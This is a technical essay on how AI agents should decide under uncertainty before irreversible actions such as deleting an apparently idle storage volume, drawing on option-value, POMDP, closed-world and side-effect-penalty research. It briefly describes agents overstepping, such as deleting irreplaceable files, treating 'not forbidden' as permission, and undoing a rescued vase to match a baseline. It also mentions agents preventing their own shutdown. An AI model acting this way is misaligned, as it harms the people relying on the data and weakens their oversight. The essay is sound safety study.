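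Fisher and Hanemann illustrate this with a wild relative of corn, found in a remote part of Jalisco, Mexico, that might improve commercial crops. In their partly hypothetical figures, the expected future benefit is $3.111 billion from development and only $0.763 billion from preservation. The option value is $0.328 billion, so the planner should leave the land alone unless development brings at least that much more than preservation in the present period.

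An irreversible step can be a mistake even when its expected value is positive. If the chance that somebody uses the volume were only 0.1 per cent, deleting it at once would be worth 0.499, but waiting to find out for certain would be worth 0.999 before subtracting any loss from the delay. Traeger (2013), in *What's the Option?*, splits the value of waiting into two parts. Here 0.499 comes from still being able to delete the volume later without learning anything, and the other 0.5, the option value, comes from learning. The agent should wait if the loss from delay is less than 0.5. If the loss is larger, the agent should delete the volume now even though the option value is still 0.5, so a positive option value alone does not justify waiting.

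Economists have disputed how widely the argument applies. *Uncertainty, Learning, and the Irreversibility Effect* (Narain, Hanemann and Fisher, 2002) reports that Arrow, Fisher and Henry established it for all-or-nothing choices and for benefits that rise in proportion to the investment. Later work suggested that it often fails when an investor can choose any amount and the benefits do not rise in proportion. Narain and colleagues argue that it holds more widely than this later work suggested, and that the real exceptions are rather special. Deleting a single volume is an all-or-nothing choice, so it falls within the undisputed case.

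Waiting helps only if the agent learns something in the meantime. The OECD's *Quasi-option value* notes that delaying a public project gains nothing when nobody can resolve the ignorance. Fisher and Hanemann assume that the news about θ arrives whatever the planner does with the land. But an agent that leaves a volume alone for a month may know no more at the end than at the start. Blocking access produces information, because a user who can no longer reach the volume has a reason to complain.

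However, the complaint has to arrive before the deletion. If a tenth of the volumes in use draw no complaint in time, a volume that draws none has a 0.52 per cent chance of being in use, and the agent still should not delete it. The plan breaks even only if about 98 per cent of the volumes in use draw a complaint in time. A job that runs once a quarter may not need the volume during a two-week block, so the agent would have to wait at least a quarter before it could treat silence as permission.

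If users do complain in time, blocking access first is worth 0.8 − 6p, where p is the chance that the volume is in use. Deleting it at once is worth 1 − 501p, and leaving it alone is worth 0. Plotted against p, these are three straight lines, and the best the agent can do is their upper edge. *The Optimal Control of Partially Observable Markov Processes over a Finite Horizon* proves that with a limited number of steps left, the best achievable payoff always has this shape, made of flat pieces that together form a convex surface. Without further checks, the agent should delete the volume at once if p is below about 0.04 per cent, block access first if p is between about 0.04 and 13.3 per cent, and leave the volume alone if p is higher. Even two independent clean checks leave a 0.06 per cent chance of use, so the agent should still block access before it deletes the volume.

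The table compares the plans when the initial chance of use is 5 per cent. In each plan with a check or a scream test, the agent leaves the volume in place after the first sign of use.

| Plan | Expected value |
|---|---|
| Delete at once | −24.05 |
| Delete after two clean checks that read the same log | −1.79 |
| Delete after one clean check | −1.70 |
| Leave the volume alone | 0 |
| Delete after two independent clean checks | 0.42 |
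| Block access, then delete if nobody complains | 0.50 |
| Delete after three independent clean checks | 0.51 |
| Run one check, block access if it is clean, then delete if nobody complains | 0.60 |

A fourth independent check would lower the value back to 0.41, because the effort it takes outweighs the small risk it removes. The best plan in the table uses a low-effort check to avoid most of the interruptions and a reversible step so that the agent can undo mistakes the check misses.

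### The difficulty of exact planning

An agent can solve the volume problem with a page of arithmetic, but the number of possible plans grows rapidly with each added step. With four actions and two possible observations after each, there are 64 two-step plans, 16,384 three-step plans and more than a billion four-step plans. Most are worse than some other plan, and planning algorithms save time by discarding them early. Even so, Kaelbling and colleagues reported in 1998 that their exact algorithm became impractical beyond about 15 states and 15 observations. They used approximate methods to find a very good solution to a problem with 89 states.

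A real organisation has far more states than that. The ServiceNow installation that Gupta and colleagues used had 55 workflows. If an agent knew only that each might be on or off, there would be about 36 quadrillion possible combinations, even before it considered any records.

Faster computers will not remove the difficulty in general. Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis (1987), in *The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes*, proved that planning with partially observed states is PSPACE-complete. This makes it as hard as any problem that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory and unlimited time. Efficient methods do exist for cases where the agent can see the state. They also showed that an agent most likely cannot follow an optimal policy efficiently, even with unlimited computation done beforehand. *Nonapproximability Results for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*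 shows that, for several versions of the problem, an efficient algorithm is unlikely to guarantee even a nearly optimal plan, meaning one whose result is within a fixed distance or ratio of the best.

These theorems concern the worst cases, and particular problems can have very simple solutions. In another example from Kaelbling and colleagues, an agent must choose between two doors, one hiding a tiger and the other a reward. The agent gains 10 for opening the door with the reward, loses 100 for opening the tiger's door and loses 1 each time it listens. Listening gives the correct side 85 per cent of the time. The best long-run policy is to keep listening until the agent has heard the tiger two more times on one side than on the other, then open the opposite door. If listening is right only 65 per cent of the time, the required lead rises to five. Finding the policy takes some computation,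 but an agent needs only a counter to follow it. A company could likewise do the calculation once for its idle volumes and give its agents a rule, such as to search the scheduled jobs, block access to the volume for a full quarter and only then delete it.

### Where the numbers and the states come from

Kaelbling and colleagues assume "a complete and correct model of the world dynamics". They note that a POMDP agent seems to earn reward merely for believing that it is in a good state. Under that assumption this does no harm, because the agent's beliefs match the real frequencies. If the model is wrong, the agent can expect to do well because it is mistaken, for example when it counts one log twice.

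Small errors in the inputs can reverse the decision. If the check catches 80 per cent of volumes in use instead of 90, two clean results leave a 0.23 per cent chance of use, and deletion is no longer worthwhile. Nor is it worthwhile if the check is as good as assumed but the initial chance of use is 20 per cent. The plan that combines one check with a scream test is much less sensitive to such errors. With an initial chance of 20 per cent, it is still worth 0.40, because a mistake usually loses 5 instead of 500. An agent therefore has more reason to choose reversible steps when its estimates are rough.

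A company can estimate some of these probabilities from its own records, for example by counting how many idle-looking volumes turned out to have users. That works for a figure like 5 per cent, but showing that the chance is below 0.2 per cent, where immediate deletion becomes the better choice, is much harder. To show this with 95 per cent confidence by counting alone, the company would need about 1,500 similar volumes, none of which had a user. The loss of 500 is also an estimate, and the engineer who wants the space may put it much lower than the accounts department would. A language model does not automatically keep a consistent set of such numbers, though some systems built around one do maintain explicit beliefs.

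The method also requires someone to list every possible state in advance. A list containing only "in use" and "unused" omits a volume that nobody reads but that holds the only backups of another volume. Bayes' rule cannot raise the probability of a state that isn't on the list, so the agent could run a hundred clean checks and become almost certain that deletion is safe without ever considering the backups.

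## What may an agent conclude from finding nothing?

An empty search result can mean that the item does not exist or that the search did not reach it. An agent can estimate how likely each is, as it did for the idle storage volume, but it also needs a rule for when it may treat a question as settled. Database researchers proposed one in the 1970s, and in the 1990s the builders of early software agents worked out how to limit it.

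### The closed-world assumption

Suppose an airline's database has no entry for Air Canada flight 103 going from Vancouver to Toulouse. Anyone who searches it will conclude that the flight does not go there. Reiter (1977), in *On Closed World Data Bases*, turned this habit into a general rule, the closed-world assumption: "everything that you don't know to be true may be assumed false". If DB is the database, a system that follows the rule adds to it the set

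{¬P(c) : DB ⊬ P(c)}

which contains the denial of every simple statement P(c), such as "flight 103 connects Vancouver and Toulouse", that does not follow from DB.

The rule spares people from entering negative facts, which far outnumber the positive ones in a real database. In one of Reiter's examples, four teachers and three students make twelve possible pairs, and the database lists the four pairs in which the teacher teaches the student. Ordinary logic does not let us conclude that a particular teacher doesn't teach student B, because the database has no entry to that effect. Someone would first have to enter the other eight pairs as negative facts. The rule also saves computation. Belle (2020) explains in *Logic, Probability and Action* that no general procedure can always settle what follows from an unrestricted logical theory, but that the problem becomes manageable if the theory works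 like an ordinary database.

Classical planners, programs that search for a series of actions leading to a goal, rely on the same assumption. If such a planner is told to print every file in a folder, it turns the goal into one printing task for each file in its model. In *Omnipotence Without Omniscience*, Golden, Etzioni and Weld (1994) point out that this works only if the model contains every file in the folder.

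Reiter stated that the rule presumes total knowledge of the subject, and thought that most applications justified this. The assumption is justified for an airline's timetable, because the airline decides what goes in it. It often isn't for a company's storage records, because somebody can write a script that reads a volume without telling anyone. The rule can also produce a contradiction. If a note in the records reads "accounts or payroll uses this volume", nobody can prove from the note that accounts uses it, or that payroll does. The rule therefore implies that neither uses it, which contradicts the note. Reiter showed that this cannot happen in a consistent database without such either-or entries.

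### The open-world assumption and its cost

Under the open-world assumption, whatever the records omit is unknown. An agent that follows this assumption will never take a missing record as proof that something is false, but it may never finish its task. Golden and colleagues ask how a planner told to move all the widgets to a warehouse could be certain it had moved the last one.

An agent may also keep looking for something it has already ruled out. In another of their examples, an agent wants an Alaska Airlines flight from Seattle to San Francisco for less than $80. It asks the airline, which has no such fare. Unless the agent knows that the answer covers all the airline's flights, it has to go on to ask travel agents, some of whom appear in several directories under several phone numbers. Shaked and Weld (2003) conclude in *Heuristics for Planning in Domains with Unbounded, Incomplete Information*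 that the closed-world assumption no longer holds on the internet, but the open-world assumption "leads to paralysis".

### Local closed-world knowledge

Golden and colleagues developed local closed-world knowledge (LCW) for a softbot, or software robot. LCW is knowledge that one's information about a specified matter is complete. They called it a middle position in *Tractable Closed World Reasoning with Updates* (1994) and published a journal article about it, *Sound and Efficient Closed-World Reasoning for Planning* (1997). *A Softbot-Based Interface to the Internet* (Etzioni and Weld, 1994) describes the softbot as an agent that typed commands into Unix, sent mail and searched the early internet, which is much the same kind of work as today's tool-calling agents do.

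The softbot keeps one store of facts, D_M, and another, D_C, of claims about where those facts are complete. The claim LCW(Φ) means that every true statement made by filling in the variables in Φ is in D_M.

Suppose the softbot runs the command "ls -a", which lists all the files in a folder, on the folder /tex. It sees paper.tex and proofs.tex and stores both facts in D_M. It also adds a claim to D_C:

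LCW(parent.dir(f, /tex))

This means "I know every file in /tex". With that single line, the softbot can rule out an unlimited number of other files, which it could never list.

To answer a question, the softbot first looks for the statement in D_M. If the statement is there, the softbot gives the stored value, true or false. If not, it looks in D_C for a claim that covers the statement. It answers "false" if it finds one and "unknown" otherwise. A file called foo is therefore definitely not in /tex, but might be in another folder that the softbot has not listed.

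Golden and colleagues stress that the softbot bases this claim on a command whose output is exhaustive, not on a closed-world assumption. Without the "-a", the command would leave out files whose names begin with a dot, and their description of the command requires the folder to be readable. The claim is also unjustified if a modern harness cuts a long listing down to a preview. One result is enough when a question can have only one answer. For example, counting a file's words once settles its word count, but finding one user of a volume doesn't rule out others.

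The researchers tested the softbot on file searches and moves. On 22 problems, 9 of them unsolvable, the softbot with LCW examined 420 plans, carried out 55 steps and dealt with every problem. Without LCW, it examined 3,707 plans, carried out 724 steps and ran out of time on eight problems. On a second set of 14 solvable problems, LCW reduced the steps from 140 to 55. The difference was larger in the first set because a softbot that knows it has looked everywhere can give up on an impossible task. These experiments measured effort rather than safety, and did not test what happens when a completeness claim is wrong.

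### How an agent loses this knowledge

The softbot's own actions can invalidate a completeness claim. If it knows the length of every file in a folder and then compresses one, it no longer knows that file's length. If it moves in a file of unknown length, its list of lengths becomes incomplete. If it moves a file out, the claim still holds, because the softbot knows the lengths of the remaining files. The planner detects such conflicts and resolves them by reordering its steps or, for a new file, measuring its length.

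Another user's change is more dangerous because the softbot may not detect it. If a colleague saves new.tex in /tex without the softbot's knowledge, the claim in D_C remains but is now wrong. The softbot will answer "false" if asked whether new.tex is in the folder. Before it listed the folder, it would have answered "unknown", which would have given it a reason to look.

Golden and colleagues assume that no such hidden changes occur while the planner works. They note that the softbot relaxes this assumption by giving its beliefs expiry times and recovering from the errors that outdated information causes. An expiry time depends on a guess about how often other people change things, so one that suits an archive would be much too long for a shared project folder.

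### "None, except possibly these"

LCW claims are also all-or-nothing. Babaian and Schmolze's *Efficient Open World Reasoning for Planning* gives the example of an agent that knows every fragile item in a box, then moves a cup into the box without knowing whether the cup is fragile. The agent must discard its claim to know every fragile item in the box, and so loses the knowledge that this is still true apart from the cup.

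Their system, PSIPLAN, keeps the general statement and adds an exception. For a warehouse robot, the statement "no box contains anything fragile, except possibly the box FragileStuff" becomes

[¬Box(c) ∨ ¬In(g, c) ∨ ¬Fragile(g) except {c = FragileStuff}]

where g stands for any item and c for any container. When a new box, Box10, arrives with unknown contents, the robot adds the exception {c = Box10}. It can still safely lift Box5. The exceptions also show the robot what to look up next. Suppose it must identify the containers of fragile goods bound for Boston. It knows that only B and possibly C hold any, and that C is going to Chicago. It therefore has no need to open C, and the only thing left to find out is where B is going.

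This precision takes little computation. The time needed to check a conclusion grows only in proportion to the number of statements, as long as the statements stay small and have a limited number of exceptions. But like the softbot's planner, PSIPLAN assumes that nobody else is changing the world.

The form is also useful in an agent's reports. If the agent writes "No scheduled job uses this volume, except possibly jobs in the finance project, which I could not read", the engineer knows whom to ask.

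### Plans that need no answer and plans that wait for one

Sometimes an agent can do without the missing fact. *Conformant Graphplan* (Smith and Weld, 1998) distinguishes two kinds of planning under uncertainty. A conformant plan has no branches and works in every state that is possible, while a contingent plan branches on what the agent finds when it looks. If a nurse cannot tell whether an instrument is sterile, the conformant plan is to sterilise it anyway, and the contingent plan is to test it first and sterilise it only if necessary.

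In Smith and Weld's main example, one of two packages contains a bomb, and dunking that package in a toilet disarms the bomb. Dunking both packages therefore works wherever the bomb is. But if the first package clogs the toilet, the agent can't dunk the second, and no conformant plan remains. The planner must therefore consider what each action would do in every possible state, including states where the action is unnecessary.

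For the storage volume, copying the contents elsewhere before deletion is a conformant way to prevent data loss, because it preserves the data whether or not anybody uses it. It does not prevent interruptions, because a quarterly job will still look for the volume in its old place. Copying can also create a new problem, as with the clogged toilet. If the copy has to go into the same nearly full account, it may use up the space that other programs need.

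Smith and Weld recommend contingent plans when looking takes few resources and acting takes many or is dangerous, which is usually true of deletions. A plan for deleting a volume needs three branches, because the search for users can find one, be complete and find none, or be incomplete and find none. The agent should leave the volume alone in the first case and can delete it in the second. In the third, it should look further, ask someone or block access before it deletes anything.

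### Which searches show that no one uses the volume

The table shows what the agent may conclude from several searches that find nothing.

| Search | What the agent may conclude | What it could have missed |
|---|---|---|
| The cloud provider's list of current attachments | No machine has the volume attached now | A machine that attaches it once a quarter |
| The activity log for the past thirty days | The log contains no reads or writes from that period | Earlier use, and kinds of access that the log leaves out |
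| The owner field | Nobody filled in the field | An owner |
| Scheduled jobs in one project | No job in that project refers to the volume by the name searched for | Jobs in other projects, and jobs that use the volume's ID |
| A question to the accounts department | The person who replied knows of no use by accounts | Other departments, and anything that person does not know |

If the first search finds nothing, the agent can conclude that no machine has the volume attached now, since a machine cannot attach it without appearing on the provider's list. This doesn't rule out past or future use. If the other searches find nothing, the agent can say "I found no user" but not "no one uses this".

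To draw the stronger conclusion, the agent needs a record that no user can bypass. Suppose the company's systems let only registered jobs attach volumes, and the agent can read the whole register for every project. If the volume's ID is not in the register, no job can use the volume until somebody registers a new job that uses it. The agent would still have to check that the volume does not hold another volume's backups. Few companies keep such a thorough register, so an agent will usually have to settle for the weaker conclusion. In the GPT-5.6 case, the agent could likewise draw only the weaker conclusion about the missing virtual machines, because it had searched only one namespace.

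Some tests of AI research agents blur this distinction. *From Intent to Evidence* (2026) includes tasks in which agents must prove that something does not exist. In one kind, the agent has a definite set of reports and must recognise that some of them omit a particular figure, which it can know by reading every report to the end. In another kind, the agent searches broadly for a report, finds no references to it and must deduce that the report does not exist. That may be a reasonable guess about a supposedly famous publication, but an agent that reasoned the same way in a company would conclude that an internal document did not exist because nothing linked to it.

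### "Not forbidden, so allowed"

An agent can also apply the closed-world assumption to permissions and conclude that it may delete the volume because no rule forbids it. This inference can fail even if the agent has read every company policy and none mentions the volume, because the agent still does not have the consent of whoever depends on the data.

The result also depends on which list the agent treats as complete. If it assumes it has a full list of prohibitions, it will treat everything else as allowed, whereas if it assumes it has a full list of permissions, it will treat everything else as forbidden. Firewalls, which control network traffic, often work in the second way. An agent that applied that rule to everything it does would be paralysed again, since nobody writes down permission to open each file.

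A company can avoid both extremes by matching its rules to the harm an action can do. It might let agents read whatever their accounts can open, but delete only volumes that somebody has tagged as temporary. Deleting an untagged volume is then neither forbidden nor allowed, and the agent should ask someone with the authority to decide.

*EpiSEM-Bench* (2026) tests whether agents look for evidence that an operation is permitted. It pairs a situation in which the operation is safe with one in which it is unsafe, and removes selected facts from the ordinary tool responses, so rereading the same records does not recover them. In one version, a separate tool returns all the missing facts, but only if the agent makes a valid query. The agent should then carry out the operation only in the safe case. Its steps show whether it never sought the evidence, acted too early, acted unsafely despite having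 the evidence or refused although it had permission. This is a good test when somebody has already recorded the permission, but not when the decision has yet to be made.

### Claims that go stale or that nobody writes down

Some completeness claims last longer than others. "The log contained no reads in June" will still be true next year, provided the log was complete, but "No machine has the volume attached" can become false between the check and the deletion. The softbot's planner could reorder its own steps to protect such a claim, but an agent in a company cannot reorder its colleagues' work. It may be able to block access to the volume, as in the scream test. Besides prompting complaints, the block prevents new attachments from making the claim false while the agent finishes checking.

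A language model has no equivalent of D_C unless somebody builds one; it has only the text in its context. It may write "no users found" after searching one project, and forty steps later those words don't show which project it searched or when. The softbot's store held 155 claims on average, and maintaining it added less than 15 per cent to the work of examining each plan. The softbot's planner could derive the completeness claims from command descriptions written by its programmers, but the documentation for a modern search tool may not specify whether an empty result covers everything.

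*Search Engines Never Say No* (2026) reviews evidence that tools usually fail without signalling it, and that agents treat an empty response as data. One study it cites, by Sethi and colleagues, found that an explicit error flag stopped agents from making up answers when a data-fetching tool failed. A failed search is harder to flag because the search tool cannot detect that it has missed something. It may not even return an empty result. In the paper's own experiments, the tool returns the same number of passages after the researchers have deleted the answer from its index.

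Agents also seem to notice a contradiction more readily than a gap. In *From Evidence to Action* (2026), researchers withheld records that agents needed before acting. The agents responded more when the requester said something that conflicted with the evidence than when the evidence was missing. An absent record gives a model no text to react to, so the model has to work out that the record ought to be there.

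A model might fail to do this because it does not know the rule or does not apply it unprompted. *When Absence Is Evidence* (2026) is designed to separate these possibilities. It gives models a piece of evidence and asks whether the absence of something justifies a definite "no" or only "unknown". One prompt leaves out the rule, another explains it, and a third also asks the model to reason step by step. If a model does well only with the explanation, developers could put the rule in its instructions. If it does badly even then, they would need to train it or have the harness distinguish "no" from "unknown".

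A harness could keep the missing store itself by recording each search's query, the places covered, the time and any part the agent could not read. It would keep these entries when it summarised the rest of the history. The older planners had limited success partly because they scaled badly and needed search rules written for each subject, as Shaked and Weld report. A language model can choose its next search without such rules, so the harness would only have to supply the record. But someone would still have to establish what each tool covers, and there may be nobody who knows what a company-wide search covers.

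## How should an agent act when it does not know what there is to know?

An agent cannot search for a possibility that has never occurred to it, or estimate how likely that possibility is. For example, it may never have occurred to the agent that the idle volume holds another volume's only backups. Unawareness means lacking even the concept of a fact, action or rule that matters. An unaware agent can still know that its list of possibilities is probably incomplete, and act accordingly.

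### Exploring for unknown actions

*MDPs with Unawareness* (Halpern, Rong and Saxena, 2014) studies a decision maker who knows that some available actions may be missing from their list. Someone new to a video game, for example, may press only the arrow keys because they don't know that the game also responds to eye movements. The paper adds an "explore" action to an ordinary Markov decision process. Exploring leaves the state of the world unchanged but may reveal a new action. If j actions remain undiscovered and t − 1 attempts have failed, the next attempt succeeds with probability D(j, t).

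What matters is how D changes as failures mount. Someone feeling for the power button on a new phone has a limited surface to search, so each failure makes success on the next try more likely. Someone looking for a proof may have less hope after each failure. Suppose that one action is missing and D(1, t) = 1/(t + 1)². The first attempt succeeds with probability 1/4, the second with probability 1/9, and so on. The chance that t attempts all fail is

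(1 − 1/4)(1 − 1/9) … (1 − 1/(t + 1)²) = (t + 2) / (2(t + 1))

which always stays above one half. Even with unlimited time, the decision maker has no better than an even chance of finding the action.

Halpern and colleagues proved a general version of this result, which depends on the sum D(1, 1) + D(1, 2) + D(1, 3) + .... If the sum is finite and no single attempt is certain to succeed, no algorithm can guarantee nearly optimal behaviour. If the sum grows without limit, their algorithm, URMAX, will eventually behave nearly optimally. URMAX needs only polynomial time if the sum grows at least as fast as the logarithm of the number of attempts, but may need exponential time if the sum grows much more slowly. Random trials from a finite set of possible actions have a constant chance of success, so the sum grows faster than the logarithm and URMAX needs only polynomial time.

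These results concern the long run, but an agent with one job must decide whether the next attempt is worth the effort. Suppose the agent thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that the storage provider offers a better way to free space, and finding it would be worth 5. If it exists, each search of the documentation has a 20 per cent chance of finding it and takes effort equivalent to 0.2. The first search is worth 0.5 × 0.2 × 5 = 0.5, so the agent should run it. Each failed search makes it less likely that a better way exists. After seven failures the chance is about 17 per cent and another search is worth only about 0.17, which is less than the effort it takes, so the agent should stop.

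Reading documentation is a safe way to explore, but trying an unfamiliar command may not be. URMAX also has to learn what each action does by repeating it. With ten states, a horizon of ten steps and a tolerated error of a tenth of the maximum reward, its formula requires about 64 billion trials of each action in each state. That figure is for a worst-case guarantee, and practical learners need far fewer trials, but even one trial does harm if the action deletes a volume that somebody needs.

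### Discovering that a variable is missing

In *Learning Factored Markov Decision Processes with Unawareness* (Innes and Lascarides, 2019), an agent learns from an expert who watches it and, when it is doing badly enough, names an action that would have been better in the last step. The agent interprets this advice using only the variables it knows about, and the resulting misunderstandings can reveal what it is unaware of.

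Suppose the engineer tells the agent that it should have deleted one idle volume, and later that it should have left another alone. If the two volumes are identical in everything the agent records, the advice conflicts. Since the engineer is always right in this setting, the volumes must differ in something the agent doesn't record, so the agent asks which variable differed between them. The engineer might answer, "whether the volume holds another volume's backups".

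The agent then has to fit the new variable, Z, into what it has already learned about which variables influence an outcome. Innes and Lascarides keep most of the probability on the old explanations and set aside a share ρ for versions that include Z. If G is a set of influences on an outcome, its new starting probability is

P′(G) = (1 − ρ) P(G | data) if G does not include Z

P′(G) = ρ P(G without Z | data) if G includes Z

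Innes and Lascarides set ρ to 0.1 in their experiments. An explanation that had a probability of 60 per cent then drops to 54 per cent, and the same explanation with Z added gets the other 6 per cent. The set of hypotheses itself grows, which they call reverse Bayesianism, a term from the economists Karni and Viero.

They proved that the agent's long-run error falls below the level the expert tolerates, provided that every hidden variable affects the best policy and that the best policy always finishes the task. In one experiment, a robot that had to fetch coffee began by knowing about only one of the four actions and one of the six variables. Another simulated a factory with 774,144 combinations of state and action. In both, the agent learned optimal behaviour, faster than an agent that started learning again after each discovery. A more tolerant expert never told the coffee robot that it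 could fetch an umbrella, because the robot was doing well enough without one.

The expert in these experiments knows everything relevant and is never wrong, whereas the engineer who asks for more space may be as unaware of the backups as the agent. The expert also speaks up only after a mistake. This is acceptable for a mistake like getting wet, but too late to prevent an irreversible deletion.

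### Rules about what to leave alone

An agent can also start with cautious defaults. *The First Law of Robotics* (Weld and Etzioni, 1994) proposed two for software robots, inspired by Isaac Asimov's rule that a robot may not harm a human being. In one example, which closely resembles the idle volume, a user tells a software robot to bring disk use below 90 per cent, and it does so by deleting irreplaceable documents without backing them up.

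A "dont-disturb" condition would prevent this:

dont-disturb(written.to.tape(f) ∨ isa(f, file))

This protects the statement that f is on a backup tape or is still a file, for every f. If the statement is true of f at the start, it must remain true after each step of the plan, so the agent may not delete a file that is not on tape. The agent does not have to repair cases that were already false, such as documents that somebody else lost last year.

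A "restore" condition is weaker and applies only at the end. Under restore(compressed(f)), an agent may unpack a file to search it but should recompress it afterwards. Dont-disturb conditions override the user's goal, which in turn overrides restore conditions. The softbot must therefore refuse to free up space if the only way is to destroy files with no backup, but it may leave a file uncompressed if the task requires it.

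When an action threatens a dont-disturb condition, the planner can check whether the action's effect was already true at the start, avoid the circumstances in which the action has that effect, or add a step that keeps the condition true, which here could be copying the file to tape before deleting it. It rejects the action only if none of these works.

Someone still has to write the conditions. The method also assumes that the agent has complete and correct information and that nobody else changes the world. Weld and Etzioni ended their paper by asking how to weaken those two assumptions.

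### Penalising lost options

In the late 2010s, researchers looked for a penalty that would discourage side effects without a list of things to protect. The usual form is r − βd, where r is the reward for the task, d measures how far the agent has moved the world from a baseline, and β sets the weight of the penalty. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, measured d by the states that the agent has made harder to reach:

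d(s; s′) = (1/|S|) Σ_x max(R(s′; x) − R(s; x), 0)

Here s is the current state, s′ is the baseline, |S| is the number of states, and R(s; x) measures, from 0 to 1, how easily the agent can get from s to x.

Suppose the idle volume can be available, blocked or deleted, and that the time it takes to move between these states doesn't matter. The agent can reach all three from "available" or "blocked", but cannot leave "deleted". Compared with doing nothing, blocking access has a penalty of 0 and deletion has a penalty of (1 + 1 + 0)/3 = 2/3. If deletion earns a reward of 1, it stops being worthwhile once the penalty weight β exceeds 1.5, even if nobody has told the agent that deletion is dangerous.

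Krakovna and colleagues showed why the choice of baseline matters with the example of a sushi restaurant, where a dish moves along a conveyor belt towards a hungry customer. If the baseline is the starting state, the agent has a reason to take the dish off the belt, because the customer eating it would be irreversible. In an office, the same baseline could give an agent a reason to stop colleagues from doing their work. They also tried comparing the world with what would have happened if the agent had never acted. An agent with that baseline rescued a vase from the end of a belt, collected its reward, and then put the vase back so that it would break as it would have without the agent. Comparing each action with doing nothing at that step avoided both problems.

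Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, generalised the idea to attainable utility preservation, which measures changes in the agent's ability to pursue other goals:

PENALTY(s, a) = Σ_i |Q_i(s, a) − Q_i(s, ∅)|

R_AUP(s, a) = R(s, a) − λ × PENALTY(s, a) / SCALE(s)

Q_i(s, a) is how well the agent could do at goal i after taking action a, and ∅ means doing nothing. SCALE(s) can be the sum of the Q_i(s, ∅), and λ has the same role as β. In the volume example, the two extra goals could be reading its contents and storing new files. Suppose the agent could score 10 and 8 on them after doing nothing, and 0 and 10 after deleting the volume. The penalty is then 10 + 2 = 12 and the scale is 10 + 8 = 18. With λ = 1, deletion is worth 1 − 12/18 = 0.33, so the agent deletes the volume. With λ = 2, it is worth −0.33, so the agent leaves the volume alone.

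The extra room for new files increases the penalty because the formula counts gains as well as losses. Turner and colleagues counted gains partly because an agent that prevents its own shutdown becomes better able to pursue other goals. In their small grid worlds, as few as five randomly generated goals were enough. A broken object gets in the way of many goals, so an agent that preserves its ability to pursue a random selection of goals will often preserve what people want.

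These penalties also discourage changes that people want. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021) concluded in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* that important challenges remained despite promising early results. Knowing which changes are acceptable would help an agent whose job is to free up space.

### Asking what may change

Zhang, Durfee and Singh (2018), in *Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality*, divided the features of the environment into those the agent may change, those it must not change and those it has not been told about. The agent treats the unknown features as forbidden until it asks. To avoid bothering the user unnecessarily, it asks only about those it would change under some possible set of permissions. In their example, a robot crossing a building to reach a switch might ask about the carpet on its shortest route,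 but never about a door that no sensible route passes through.

If the agent may ask about only a few features, it chooses the question with the smallest worst-case regret, meaning the most it could lose by not having asked a better question. For a question Q this is

MR(Q) = max over Q′ and F of [u(Q′, F) − u(Q, F)]

where Q′ is another question of the same size, F is the set of features that the agent may in fact change, and u is the value of the best plan open to the agent after the answer.

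Suppose an agent can carry out one of three plans. Deleting an idle volume and its old snapshots is worth 10, deleting only the volume is worth 9, and clearing a build cache is worth 8. The agent needs permission for each item, and it can ask about only two of the three. If it asks about the volume and the snapshots, as the best plan requires, and the volume turns out to be off limits, it can do nothing and may have missed a plan worth 8. If it asks about the volume and the cache, the most it can lose is the extra 1 from the snapshots. Asking about the volume and the cache is therefore better, even though it rules out the best plan.

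In 1,500 simulated trials on a grid with ten carpets, the researchers' algorithm found questions as good as those from an exhaustive search, in less time. Their follow-up, *Querying to Find a Safe Policy Under Uncertain Safety Constraints* (2020), covers cases where the agent starts without a safe plan. The agent tries to find one, or prove that none exists, with as few questions as possible on average.

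### What people have left as it is

An agent can sometimes infer what people want from the state of their environment. *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2019) argues that people have already arranged the places they live in to suit themselves. If a robot finds an intact vase in the middle of a room that its owner, Alice, often crosses, it can infer that she has been walking around the vase and does not want it broken. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) makes the same point with a spotless carpet beside a path.

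The algorithm considers what Alice might have wanted, θ, and every history τ that could have led to the state s₀ that the robot finds:

p(s₀ | θ) = Σ_τ p(τ | θ)

It then chooses the θ that makes s₀ most likely. Unlike the penalties, this method can reveal changes that people want. In one test, a toy train was still running and one of two batteries was gone. The robot inferred that Alice wanted the train to run, so it put the other battery in the train. With the relative reachability penalty, the robot counted using up the battery as damage and let the train stop.

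The algorithm failed when the vase stood far from any route that Alice would have taken. Its survival was then no evidence of her wishes, and the robot walked into it. The idle volume poses a similar problem, since a forgotten volume stays where it is without any effort. Evidence of effort is more informative. Suppose somebody renewed the volume's encryption key last month, and people do this for 80 per cent of the volumes in use but only 10 per cent of the rest. The renewal raises the chance that the volume is in use from 5 to about 30 per cent, well above the 13.3 per cent at which the agent should rule out even a temporary block.

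### Effects that the model lacks

The main objection to the penalties and to Zhang's questions is that they assume the agent already knows something about the side effects. *Avoiding Negative Side Effects of Autonomous Systems in the Open World* (Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein, 2022) raises this objection and defines negative side effects as undesired effects that the agent's model leaves out. In the paper's example, a robot pushes a box across a room and dirties a rug because its designers never considered what the box would do to the rug. A penalty that the robot calculates from its model will be the same whether or not its route crosses the rug.

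The same problem affects the three-state example. Deletion has a penalty of 2/3 whether or not the volume holds another volume's backups, and blocking access has a penalty of 0 even if a hidden workflow erases blocked volumes after a week. Turner's random goals can protect things that nobody thought to list, but only if the agent's model or experience includes what happens to them. One version of that agent learned from experience without a model, but it needed 6,000 practice episodes and acted at random in the first 4,000. A company could allow such practice only on a copy of its systems that reproduced the hidden effects.

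An agent can reserve some probability for "something I have not thought of". Suppose it gives this 1 per cent, alongside 5 per cent for "in use" and 94 per cent for "unused". Searches that find no users can reduce the 5 per cent almost to zero, but they do not test for a harm the agent has not imagined. After a hundred clean searches, the reserve is still about 1.05 per cent. If such a harm would mean a loss of 500, deletion has an expected value of about −4.3, so the agent should not delete the volume however often it repeats the same kind of search. It can still take reversible steps, which keep their option value. The size of the reserve is hard to choose, because an agent that applied the same large reserve to every action would never finish anything. For deletions, a company could base the reserve on how often past ones caused harm that nobody had considered.

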